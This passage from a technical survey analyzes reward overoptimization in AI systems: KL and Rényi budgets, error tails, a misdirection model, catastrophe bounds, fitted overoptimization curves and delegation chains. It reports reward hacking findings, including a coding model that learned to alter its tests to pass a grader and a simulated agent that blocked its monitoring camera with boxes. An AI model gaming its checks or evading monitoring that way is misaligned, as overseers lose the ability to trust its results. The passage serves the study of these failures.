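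The Rényi column moves in the opposite direction because this divergence penalizes multiplying the probability of rare events by a large factor. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a Rényi budget limits the proxy score for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores. In their experiments with language models, it also kept the proxy closer to the true score than a KL penalty did.

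A KL budget also works better when the score has a ceiling. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that when an automatic checker marks each answer in training as a pass or a fail, a small KL budget keeps cheating rare, provided the starting model rarely cheats. If the starting model cheats once in 1,000 answers, a budget of 0.1 nats allows cheating on at most about 4 per cent of answers, while 1 nat allows 22 per cent. But capping a score can do harm where extremes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would have no reason to care about huge losses if its developer clipped its rewards.

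Their theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, and real proxies may not have the required tails. They examined two open reward models (the models developers use for scoring in training), and the scores looked mostly thin-tailed. They also searched for text with extremely high scores. A policy that used the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and gain only 0.03 points of reward. Both models were small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text.

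### Errors that fall on bad options

Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the true score without limit if the error has thin tails and is independent of the true score, and the true score has no upper limit. But earlier experiments had found that true scores fell as language models optimized their reward models harder. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true score.

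Thin tails and an average error of zero at every true score aren't enough to prevent this. In their counterexample, the true score is a standard normal, and the proxy is exact except for options with true scores between −1 and 1, where it has a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2. A proxy score above 6 is then about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error than from an excellent one. However selective the executor becomes, the average true score of its choices stays below 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. Working it through gives 1, the upper edge of the band, but either way the executor never gets the excellent options.)

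El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case. The error again has a mean of zero and the same variance for every true score, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection strengthens, it increasingly favours these options, and the expected true score falls without limit. A developer who checked only the error's mean and variance would not detect the problem.

A thinner tail isn't always safer either. In the case where Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the true score falls towards its minimum, the score falls as 1/m^(b−1), where m is the proxy threshold and a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 5, doubling the threshold cuts the true score to a sixteenth, compared with a quarter in the earlier example, where b = 3.

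El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers understate how much past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a 0.8 correlation with the true goal. Yet the setting that scored highest on their measure scored only 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

### Misdirection

In the models so far, each option's error is a matter of chance. An executor that misunderstands its objective is more likely to be wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose the principal wants movement in one direction, and the executor moves a distance d at an angle θ (theta) to it. The true value is

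d cos θ − (λ/2)(d sin θ)²

The first term is progress in the intended direction. The second is the harm from sideways movement, and λ (lambda) sets how fast it grows. The harm is quadratic because small side effects often do almost no damage. A worker who mentions the survey at the end of a call annoys hardly anyone, but one who spends five minutes asking for a top mark drives customers away.

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives cos θ = λd sin²θ, so the best distance is

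d* = cos θ / (λ sin²θ)

The value is zero when d = 0 and again when d cos θ = (λ/2)d² sin²θ, which is at exactly 2d*. Beyond that point, the principal would have been better off without the executor, and the loss has no floor. With λ = 1:

| Angle | Best distance | Highest true value | Value turns negative beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 131 | 65.3 | 262 |
| 10° | 32.7 | 16.1 | 65.3 |
| 20° | 8.0 | 3.8 | 16.1 |
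| 40° | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

When an executor's aim is off by 10°, each step makes 98 per cent of the progress of a perfectly aimed step. An executor that moves 10 units delivers a value of 8.3 and seems to have read the objective very well. One that moves 100 units in the same direction delivers a value of −52.

For small angles, halving the angle roughly quadruples the best distance. A more capable executor therefore stays safe if its distance grows no faster than the inverse square of its angle. Suppose training doubles an executor's distance. If training also improves its aim from 20° to 10°, the principal has a larger safety margin than before. But if its aim stays at 20°, an executor that started at the best distance now goes far enough to erase the whole gain.

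Distance can be converted to KL divergence if the base policy's options form a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction. A divergence of K nats then moves the average option by up to √(2K). At 20°, the true value peaks at about 32 nats and returns to zero at about 129, because it reaches zero at twice the peak's distance, and doubling the distance takes four times the divergence.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published work, and it also measures misreading as an angle. It treats the true and proxy rewards as vectors, after removing the parts that don't affect how they rank policies. If the angle between them is zero, both rewards rank all policies the same way. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the agent's policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along one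 face after another. If the angle is below 90°, the true reward nearly always rises at first, but moving along a later face can lower it.

In their experiments on small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. The experiments deliberately covered a wide range of settings, so this figure is not an estimate for real systems. Their losses are also limited because the set of policies is limited, while the loss under misdirection grows for as long as the executor can keep moving. Which model fits better depends on how far the executor can move.

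Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall, given an upper limit on the angle. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) doubt that developers of general-purpose AI can have that kind of knowledge. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because harmless and disastrous errors look alike until optimization is strong. They conclude that developers should set a firm limit on optimization. The example of harm that begins at one option in 4 million supports their claim about the breaking point. Their argument is weaker where a developer can measure the true score while increasing strength in small steps and can undo a step that goes too far.

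### When a loss counts as a catastrophe

A fall in the true score may only cancel earlier gains. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines a worse outcome and analyzes when strong optimization leads to it. In the paper's model, a designer gives an agent a proxy that scores outcomes, not actions. The agent knows its environment and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

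They define catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value is the best expected true score of an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot with random control software falls over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected true score of a highly capable agent that optimizes a score unrelated to what the designer wants. It is typically much lower, because such an agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal, though an agent that optimized for harming the designer could do even worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T, which can be anywhere from the contemporary value down to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.

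Later the same year, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) replaced both reference values. The upper one became the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one became the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution. In the computer game Minecraft, this might mean a world of randomly placed blocks where a city used to be. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent's result falls below the upper value, as a fraction of the distance between the two values. In a small grid example where they are 7.8 and 0, an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had built up. By this measure, a robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but far too little to be close to a catastrophe.

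### How many bits a safe proxy needs

With the first definition, Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy which keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold must carry at least

(1/p) × KL(T‖q)

bits of information about the true objective. Here q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and KL(T‖q) compares two coins that land heads with probabilities T and q. The number p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome.

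A special case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome is safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and the outcomes fall at random into L groups. The environment makes only one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, so the top-scoring outcome has to be safe in enough of the L groups. Getting a safe outcome to score highest takes some information about each group. Because outcomes are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the bits add up over all L groups. Each outcome is attainable with probability 1/L, so L = 1/p.

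For T = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the KL factor is 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits (about 0.3 megabytes) if p is one in a million, and at least 290 megabytes or so if p is one in a billion. Both are achievable. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent, reasoning that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. For the KL factor alone to reach a terabyte with T = 0.5, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That isn't absurd if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, since almost every conceivable record is noise. But their figure depends on describing outcomes in that much detail.

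### How much rests on independent rewards

The theorem assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. Learning that one blackout is bad would then tell you nothing about a second blackout that differs from it in a single sensor reading. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences aren't like this, and they prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known classes. All outcomes in a class have the same true score, and scores are independent between classes. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of attaining some outcome in a class.

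They argue that this need not reduce the bound much. If the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in a class are either all attainable or all unattainable, the class is no easier to reach than any single member.

The bound is very sensitive to that condition. Suppose a class contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Broad classes that people care about, such as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt", probably resemble this case more than the earlier one, because there is almost always some way to bring them about.

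Another assumption has the same effect: the theorem requires the set of results the agent can achieve to be unrelated to what the designer wants. But people have spent centuries shaping the world to their liking, so results close to the present state are likely to be easier to reach and better than average.

The bound still supports only the claim that a fixed proxy is unsafe under unlimited optimization if the designer's preferences don't reduce to a manageable number of broad, attainable classes. It can't establish whether they do. It also applies only when the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, whereas a manager can correct a worker's target along the way.

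### Some pressure beats none

The last theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. Like the bounded-rational agent earlier, this agent trades off expected proxy score against KL divergence from its base policy, and a larger β means more optimization pressure. The base policy chooses at random among the plans that look equally good to someone with no information. The theorem's only condition is that some of those plans turn out better than others. Then, however few bits the designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive β that together do better than the contemporary value.

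The proof uses a proxy equal to η (eta) times the true score plus independent Gaussian noise, so a tiny η means the proxy carries almost no information about the true score. As β increases from zero, the expected true score initially rises at a rate of η times the variance of the true score among the base plans. That rate is positive whenever the plans' true scores differ, so a little pressure always helps.

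Gaussian noise did no lasting damage in the first model of this section, but strong optimization of this proxy can end in catastrophe. This is probably because most simple plans lead to a few ordinary outcomes, while rare, clever plans lead to an enormous variety of strange ones, each with its own noise. The highest noise values then occur mainly among strange outcomes, which are worse on average, so the error is no longer independent of the true score across plans.

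The theorem guarantees that a useful amount of pressure exists but doesn't show how to find it. If η is tiny, the guaranteed improvement may also be too small to notice.

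## Setting the numbers from measured overoptimization curves

The misdirection model needs an angle and a rate of harm, and nobody can look these up for a real executor. A developer can instead strengthen an executor in steps, measure the true score at each step and fit a curve to the results. This overoptimization curve gives a chain model realistic numbers for a single layer. Most published curves come from language models that answer one request at a time, so applying them to a chain requires extra assumptions.

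### A large model in place of people

Paying people to supply true scores is expensive, because they have to rate thousands of answers at every level of strength. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model instead. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers to general instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and used them as proxies.

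An executor, usually a model with 1.2 billion parameters, optimized its answers against one of the proxies using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

This pattern is an average over many prompts, so a fitted curve can't predict what an executor will do with a particular request. Results for single prompts are much less orderly. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among ten samples. With 100 samples the top-scoring answer was about a tornado, and with 30,000 it was about a pothole.

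### The best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score under best-of-n follows

d(α − βd)

and that under reinforcement learning it follows

d(α − β ln d)

In both formulas, a higher α makes the early gain larger, and a higher β makes the gain disappear sooner. The values of α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies.

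"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results of later experiments with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data. The paper's reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. The paper also tried versions without this fault, but they either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

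Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the location of the peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the value of d at which the maximum occurs. The whole gain is gone at four times the divergence at the peak under best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

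The two methods also use KL at very different rates. Best-of-n searches close to the base policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore takes more KL both to improve and to reach the later decline. A modeller can't use one method's constants for the other. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats and the reinforcement learning curve at about 403. For reinforcement learning, illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give a peak at about 16 nats, with a height similar to that of the best-of-n peak.

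Reinforcement learning and sampling look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. A modeller who puts a trained executor and a sampling executor in the same chain would do better to match them by proxy gain than by KL divergence, but should still expect some difference.

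Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues suspect that the result depends on their training settings.

### Model size and strength

Gao and colleagues compared executors with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy for both. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, though the researchers had expected the larger executor to overoptimize sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. Repeating the comparison with a much larger proxy gave similar results.

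A later experiment covers a wider range of model sizes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions and rewarded them for meeting items on a checklist. One language model checked the answers during training, and three stronger ones checked them again afterwards. When the training checker was weak, the three stronger models unanimously rejected about 39 per cent of the items it newly credited early in training. This share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end, whether the trained model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

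Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. They trained models to write stories, and other language models judged which of two stories was better. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, a model with 8 billion parameters reached its best gold score near training step 130 and one with 4 billion near step 320. Two smaller models peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. However, these are training steps, not nats, and the larger model may have moved further at each step. The surviving KL records are too heavily processed to show whether it did.

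A larger executor may have a better base policy or learn faster, but its d still depends on how much sampling or training its developer applies. Replacing a small executor with a large one is therefore not by itself a reason to raise the optimization strength in the model.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct alignment methods, which adjust a language model to favour the answers people preferred over the ones they rejected more than its starting version did. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their true score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to one from the dataset.

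The win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. With loose budgets, the largest models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't show which of the two is right.

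The smallest model overoptimized soonest, almost from the start, which looks like the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. This is probably because a directly trained model is its own proxy. Its score for an answer is, in effect, how much more likely the answer is under the trained model than under the starting version. A smaller model is therefore a less accurate proxy for people's preferences. Rafailov and colleagues found that weaker models relied much more on answer length, a simple feature. Gao and colleagues changed the executor's size while keeping its proxy fixed, whereas changing the model's size in direct alignment also changes the interpretive error.

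### The limit set by the data

A proxy learned from few examples can't support much optimization. Aouad and colleagues extend the square-root bound on score gains to take this into account. If the true scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the proxy comes from M comparisons between pairs of answers, then the gain is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the divergence in nats and p is the chance that a given answer in the data is a candidate for the current request. The data term has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons carry no information about any other answer, so the executor can do no better than choose the best of the relevant ones. The earlier limit of √(2 ln N) on the best of N draws then explains the logarithm.

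With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1 per cent, the data term is 8.7 nats, and a KL budget above that allows no further gain under this bound. More data raises the limit very slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only 38 per cent.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, a fixed language model generated 8,192 answers. They then found the highest average gold score each proxy could reach with any n up to 8,192.

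These peaks closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, barely more than ln M (99.0 per cent) but far more than √M (80.3 per cent) or a straight line in M (57.1 per cent). For the larger proxies, statistical tests favoured the square root of ln M when the labels were free of noise. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fits ranged from 94.7 to 96.3 per cent, and ln M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The evidence is strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but weaker for the square root.

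The experiment doesn't show whether the gold score levels off or falls after its peak. Each fitted point is the peak of a curve, so the formula would fit equally well in either case. The theorem gives an upper bound, which would allow a plateau, and the paper reports no rate of decline. A modeller can use this formula for the height of the peak but needs a curve like Gao's for what happens beyond it.

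### Other shapes

Several later experiments also showed a rise and then a fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports this pattern in best-of-n accuracy on school maths problems, whose correct answers are known, so the curve doesn't depend on a gold model. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, scores on a separate health benchmark peaked at training step 200 under the weak checker and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Under a stronger checker, they were still rising at the end of training.

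Some curves barely rise. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve maths problems, using language models as judges that saw no reference answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, but average accuracy never improved by more than 4 percentage points. With one judge of a billion parameters, accuracy fell from 33 to 2 per cent while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. The trained models fooled inaccurate judges more thoroughly than accurate ones. For executors like these, α is close to zero, and a modeller who assumes some early benefit will be too optimistic.

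In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) offer a theorem that under best-of-n, any bounded, non-negative true score either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. By this theorem, the score can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem needs a further condition. Suppose an answer has a true score of 1 if its proxy rank is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and 0 otherwise. The expected true score of best-of-n is then

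0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The selected output's average true score is 0.40 with one sample, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 45 and 0.63 with 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. It would turn at most once if the average true score, plotted against the proxy's ranking, turned no more than once. Many proxies may meet this condition, but a developer who sees one peak can't rule out a later recovery or a second fall.

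### Calibrating one layer

To calibrate an executor, a developer has to fix its base policy, its proxy and a trusted measure of the true score. The developer then collects a large pool of answers from the base policy for each of many prompts, and scores every answer with both the proxy and the trusted measure.

The developer doesn't need new samples for each n. Rank the N answers in a pool from the lowest proxy score to the highest. In a random subset of n answers, the one ranked i wins if the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The chance of this is

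C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers and n = 2, the answers ranked second, third and fourth win in one, two and three of the six possible pairs. Weighting the true scores by these chances gives the expected true score for every n up to N. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used an estimator of this kind.

The next step is to convert each n into d = √KL, using the best-of-n formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and divide each gain by its d. If the gain is d(α − βd), the result is α − βd, a straight line in d. In an invented example, the true score rises by 0.83 standard deviations with ten samples and by 0.95 with 1,000. The values of d are 1.18 and 2.43, so the divided gains are 0.70 and 0.39. The line through these two points falls by 0.25 for each unit of d and reaches 1 at d = 0, so α = 1 and β = 0.25.

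| Samples | KL in nats | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. A developer who compared only the two measured points would think that more samples were still helping. In practice, the fit should use many values of n and leave out the largest ones, so that the developer can check the prediction against them.

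If the only aim is to find the best n, no curve is necessary. Khalaf and colleagues set the derivative of the expected true score to zero and solve for n directly. With u for an answer's proxy rank between 0 and 1, the best n makes the average of

(true score) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹

over the base policy's answers equal zero. They tested this method on proxies with 44 million parameters, using 12,600 answers to each prompt. Some proxies disagreed with the gold model so badly that the best choice was not to optimize at all.

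The fitted constants apply only to the set-up in which they were measured. For instance, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that reward hacking developed faster when training used a fifth of the usual problems. This is probably because a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each question.

### Interpretive error as α and β

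Suppose the true score has a standard deviation of 1, and a layer's error is Gaussian, independent of the true score, and has variance v. The gain under best-of-n is then the expected maximum of n standard normal draws divided by √(1 + v). For n between 10 and 1,000, that maximum is about 1.3d, so α is about 1.3/√(1 + v) and β is close to zero. A measured α of 1 would correspond to v of about 0.7.

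Gao and colleagues interpret α in much the same way, as reflecting ordinary noise in the proxy. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If the proxy score rises by 1.2d while the true score follows the calibrated curve, then at d = 2 the proxy gain is 2.4 and the true gain is 1, a shortfall of 1.4. The difference between the slopes accounts for 0.4 of the shortfall, and the βd² term for the other 1.

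The misdirection model produces both terms at once. In that model, a divergence of d² moves the average option by up to √2 × d. Substituting this distance gives

true value = √2 cos θ × d − λ sin²θ × d²

This is the best-of-n curve, with α = √2 cos θ and β = λ sin²θ. It is exact for an exponentially tilted policy and approximate for best-of-n. The calibrated values correspond to θ = 45° and λ = 0.5. The executor's actual angle could be smaller, because independent noise also lowers α, so a smaller angle with some noise would give the same curve.

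When the angle is small, better aim mainly lowers β. With λ = 1, improving the aim from 20° to 10° cuts β to about a quarter of its value but raises α only from 1.33 to 1.39. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where one value of α fitted proxies of every size and β fell steadily as the proxies grew. Under best-of-n, both constants changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size.

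A modeller can therefore represent a poor reader with the constants of a small proxy and a good reader with those of a large one. If α stays at 1 and β falls from 0.25 to 0.125, the peak gain doubles and the divergence at the peak rises from 4 nats to 16. Reaching the peak then takes 24 million samples instead of 147, so the better reader would probably never reach it by sampling alone.

The amount of data used to train the proxy can also represent interpretive error. In Gao's experiments, proxies learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Guessing gives a prediction error of 0.693. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times reduced the error only from 0.686 to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. By analogy, a worker who has misunderstood a target needs new examples of what the manager wants, not the same ones again.

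A modeller should take α and β from a measured curve where possible, because the proxy's accuracy on a fixed test is a less reliable guide to them. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal prediction error are equally robust to optimization. But Raychev and colleagues found that a judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better story writer than a later version with 82.3 per cent. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed test than judges that answered at once, yet produced lower peak gold scores in seven of eight comparisons.

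### Rounds of training and layers of delegation

Developers often interrupt reinforcement learning to collect new human ratings and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues work out what their formula implies if the executor covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh proxy. A round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up k of these gives

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra rounds add βd ln k to the score. With the illustrative reinforcement learning values, splitting the distance to the single-round peak into three rounds raises the gain from 1.01 to 2.13. The formula can't hold for every k, because it implies that ten rounds can achieve ten times the best gain from a single round. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

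The formula also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds, with fresh labels from a gold model in each. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive. Improvements became small after about three rounds. The best version trained each new proxy on all the labels so far and restarted the executor from its base policy. The proxies therefore improved between rounds, contrary to the assumption of constant α and β. A version that continued from the previous round's executor, as the formula assumes, did much worse, because an executor that had overoptimized early was hard to repair.

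The k layers of a chain combine differently from k rounds. Distances add across rounds because each round moves the same policy further from its starting point, whereas divergences add across layers because each layer makes different choices. Two rounds with d = 2 each reach a distance of 4, or 16 nats, while two layers with d = 2 each have a total divergence of 8 nats, or a combined d of about 2.83.

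The other difference is that the extra ln k term comes from feedback, with someone consulting the source of the true score before every round. In an ordinary chain, nobody corrects the errors on the way down, so a longer chain does not gain this term. A chain in which the owner reviews each layer's instructions before the next layer acts would come closer to the formula.

On the calibrated best-of-n curve, if two layers each have d = 2 and pursue the same faulty proxy, and the curve depends only on their total divergence, the true gain is 0.83. One layer alone would produce a gain of 1.00, so adding the two layers' separate gains would wrongly give 2.00. The 0.83 figure assumes that both layers have the same error, which real layers seldom do.

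Measured curves also start from a proxy trained directly on the gold model's labels, whereas a lower layer in a chain of delegation learns from another layer's proxy. The stories experiment contains a chain of this kind. Reddit users' votes were used to train the gold model, which agreed with them on 79 per cent of pairs, and the gold model's labels were used to train the judges. One judge agreed with the gold model on 83 per cent of pairs. If the errors were independent, that judge would agree with the original voters on only about 69 per cent. For a chain, α and β should describe the effect of each layer's optimization on the principal's score, not on the score of the layer above.

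The calibration may also fail when an upper layer optimizes, because measuring the worker's curve on ordinary instructions doesn't reveal how the worker responds to the unusual ones that a strong manager might send.

### Gold models, long tasks and manipulation

Researchers usually choose a gold model much larger than the proxies because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The gap between the gold model and a proxy is then a reasonable stand-in for the gap between people and a proxy, but the gold model also has faults. In the riddle about holes and water, Gao's gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct one, a sponge.

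Optimization can exploit such faults without any visible effect on the curve. In one of the story-writing runs by Raychev and colleagues, 94 per cent of the outputs with the best gold scores began with the same line. A different language model compared stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those that the gold model had rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases, little better than chance. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with a strong checker, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. A curve fitted to a gold model doesn't include the gap between the gold model and the people it replaces, and the scores those people would give may peak earlier.

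Most of these experiments involve a single answer to a single prompt. Over a longer task, an executor can take steps that are harmless by themselves and earn extra reward only in combination. *MONA* (2025) studies a simulated agent that moves boxes into a hole and can earn extra reward by first using boxes to block the camera that monitors it. The more boxes it needed to block the camera, the further ahead the agent could optimize without learning to do this. In such a task, a curve measured on single steps or short plans would show no decline, because the decline begins only when the executor can plan far enough ahead.

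Every formula in this section treats the proxy as fixed, but the agent with the camera also changes the measurement. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 series models were too weak to manipulate a proxy, and warned that their laws might break down for stronger models. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a case of such manipulation in OpenAI's training of coding models. The grader checked only whether the code passed its tests, and the model learned to alter the tests, with cheating attempts reaching nearly 80 per cent. If an executor can do this, a modeller has to include access to the grader in the executor's reach, because α and β measured without that access don't predict how the executor will behave.

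## Whether strength does more harm at the top or the bottom: the arguments

Suppose a company has two AI models, one far more capable than the other, and must make one the manager and the other the worker. Calibration shows how strongly each model can optimize before its own choices go wrong, but not which job makes the capable model more dangerous. It might do more harm as the worker, because the worker acts on the most distorted version of the objective, or as the manager, because the manager decides what everyone below it will pursue.

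### One strong layer and one weak one

The simplest comparison uses Gaussian errors that are independent of the true score, which never cause a reversal in a single layer. In a hypothetical chain, the manager picks a plan and the worker picks a way of carrying it out. Each choice adds its own part to the true score, and each part has a variance of 1 across the options. The manager's error has a variance of 0.25. The worker inherits an error of that size and adds another of the same size, so its error has a variance of 0.5. One layer takes the best of 1,000 options and the other takes the best of ten.

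Each layer's true gain is mₙ/√(1 + v), and its shortfall is v times that gain. With a strong manager, the true gain of the chain is

3.24/√1.25 + 1.54/√1.5 ≈ 2.90 + 1.26 = 4.16

| | True gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the best of ten | 2.63 | 0.97 |
| Strong manager, weak worker | 4.16 | 1.35 |
| Weak manager, strong worker | 4.02 | 1.67 |

With errors this mild, strengthening either layer helps the owner, and it hardly matters which. When the two choices have equal weight, the strong worker brings 3 per cent less true gain than the strong manager and 23 per cent more shortfall. If the worker's choice mattered more than about 1.1 times as much as the manager's, the strong worker would bring the larger true gain but still have the larger shortfall.

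### The case against a strong worker

The argument that strength does more harm at the bottom has three premises: misreadings accumulate on the way down, only the last layer acts directly on the world, and the loss from a misreading grows faster than the strength applied to it. If all three hold, the strongest optimization should happen at the top of the chain, where the objective is least distorted.

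There is some direct evidence of accumulation. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies handoffs between language-model agents, where the receiving agent often sees a summary instead of the full context. A finding can remain in the summary but lose its force. For example, a rule against phoning customers who have opted out might become a remark that some customers dislike calls.

The misdirection model shows what accumulation does to a strong executor. Suppose each layer turns the objective by a small angle e. If the turns are independent and there are many directions in which to go wrong, the turns are nearly at right angles to one another. Their squares then add up, and the total angle after k layers is about e√k. For small angles, the best distance falls to about

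1/(λke²)

With λ = 1 and e = 0.1 radians (just under 6°), the best distance is about 100 for one layer, 50 for two and 25 for four. An executor that moves 50 units gains the owner about 37 if it receives the objective directly, but nothing if it is at the bottom of four layers. If every layer errs in the same direction, as copies of one model might, the angles themselves add up, and the best distance for four layers falls to about 6.

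The premise about loss also holds in this model, where enough strength always does harm.

But the formula lets only the last layer move anything. A manager's choice of plan also settles a good part of the outcome. Say the manager moves the outcome by d₁ and the worker by d₂. The manager's aim is off by e₁, and the worker inherits this error and adds e₂ at right angles to it. For small angles, the true value is about

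d₁ + d₂ − (λ/2) × [e₁²(d₁ + d₂)² + e₂²d₂²]

The table uses λ = 1 and gives the strong layer a distance of 110 and the weak one a distance of 10.

| Angles | True value, strong manager | True value, strong worker |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 47.5 | −12.5 |
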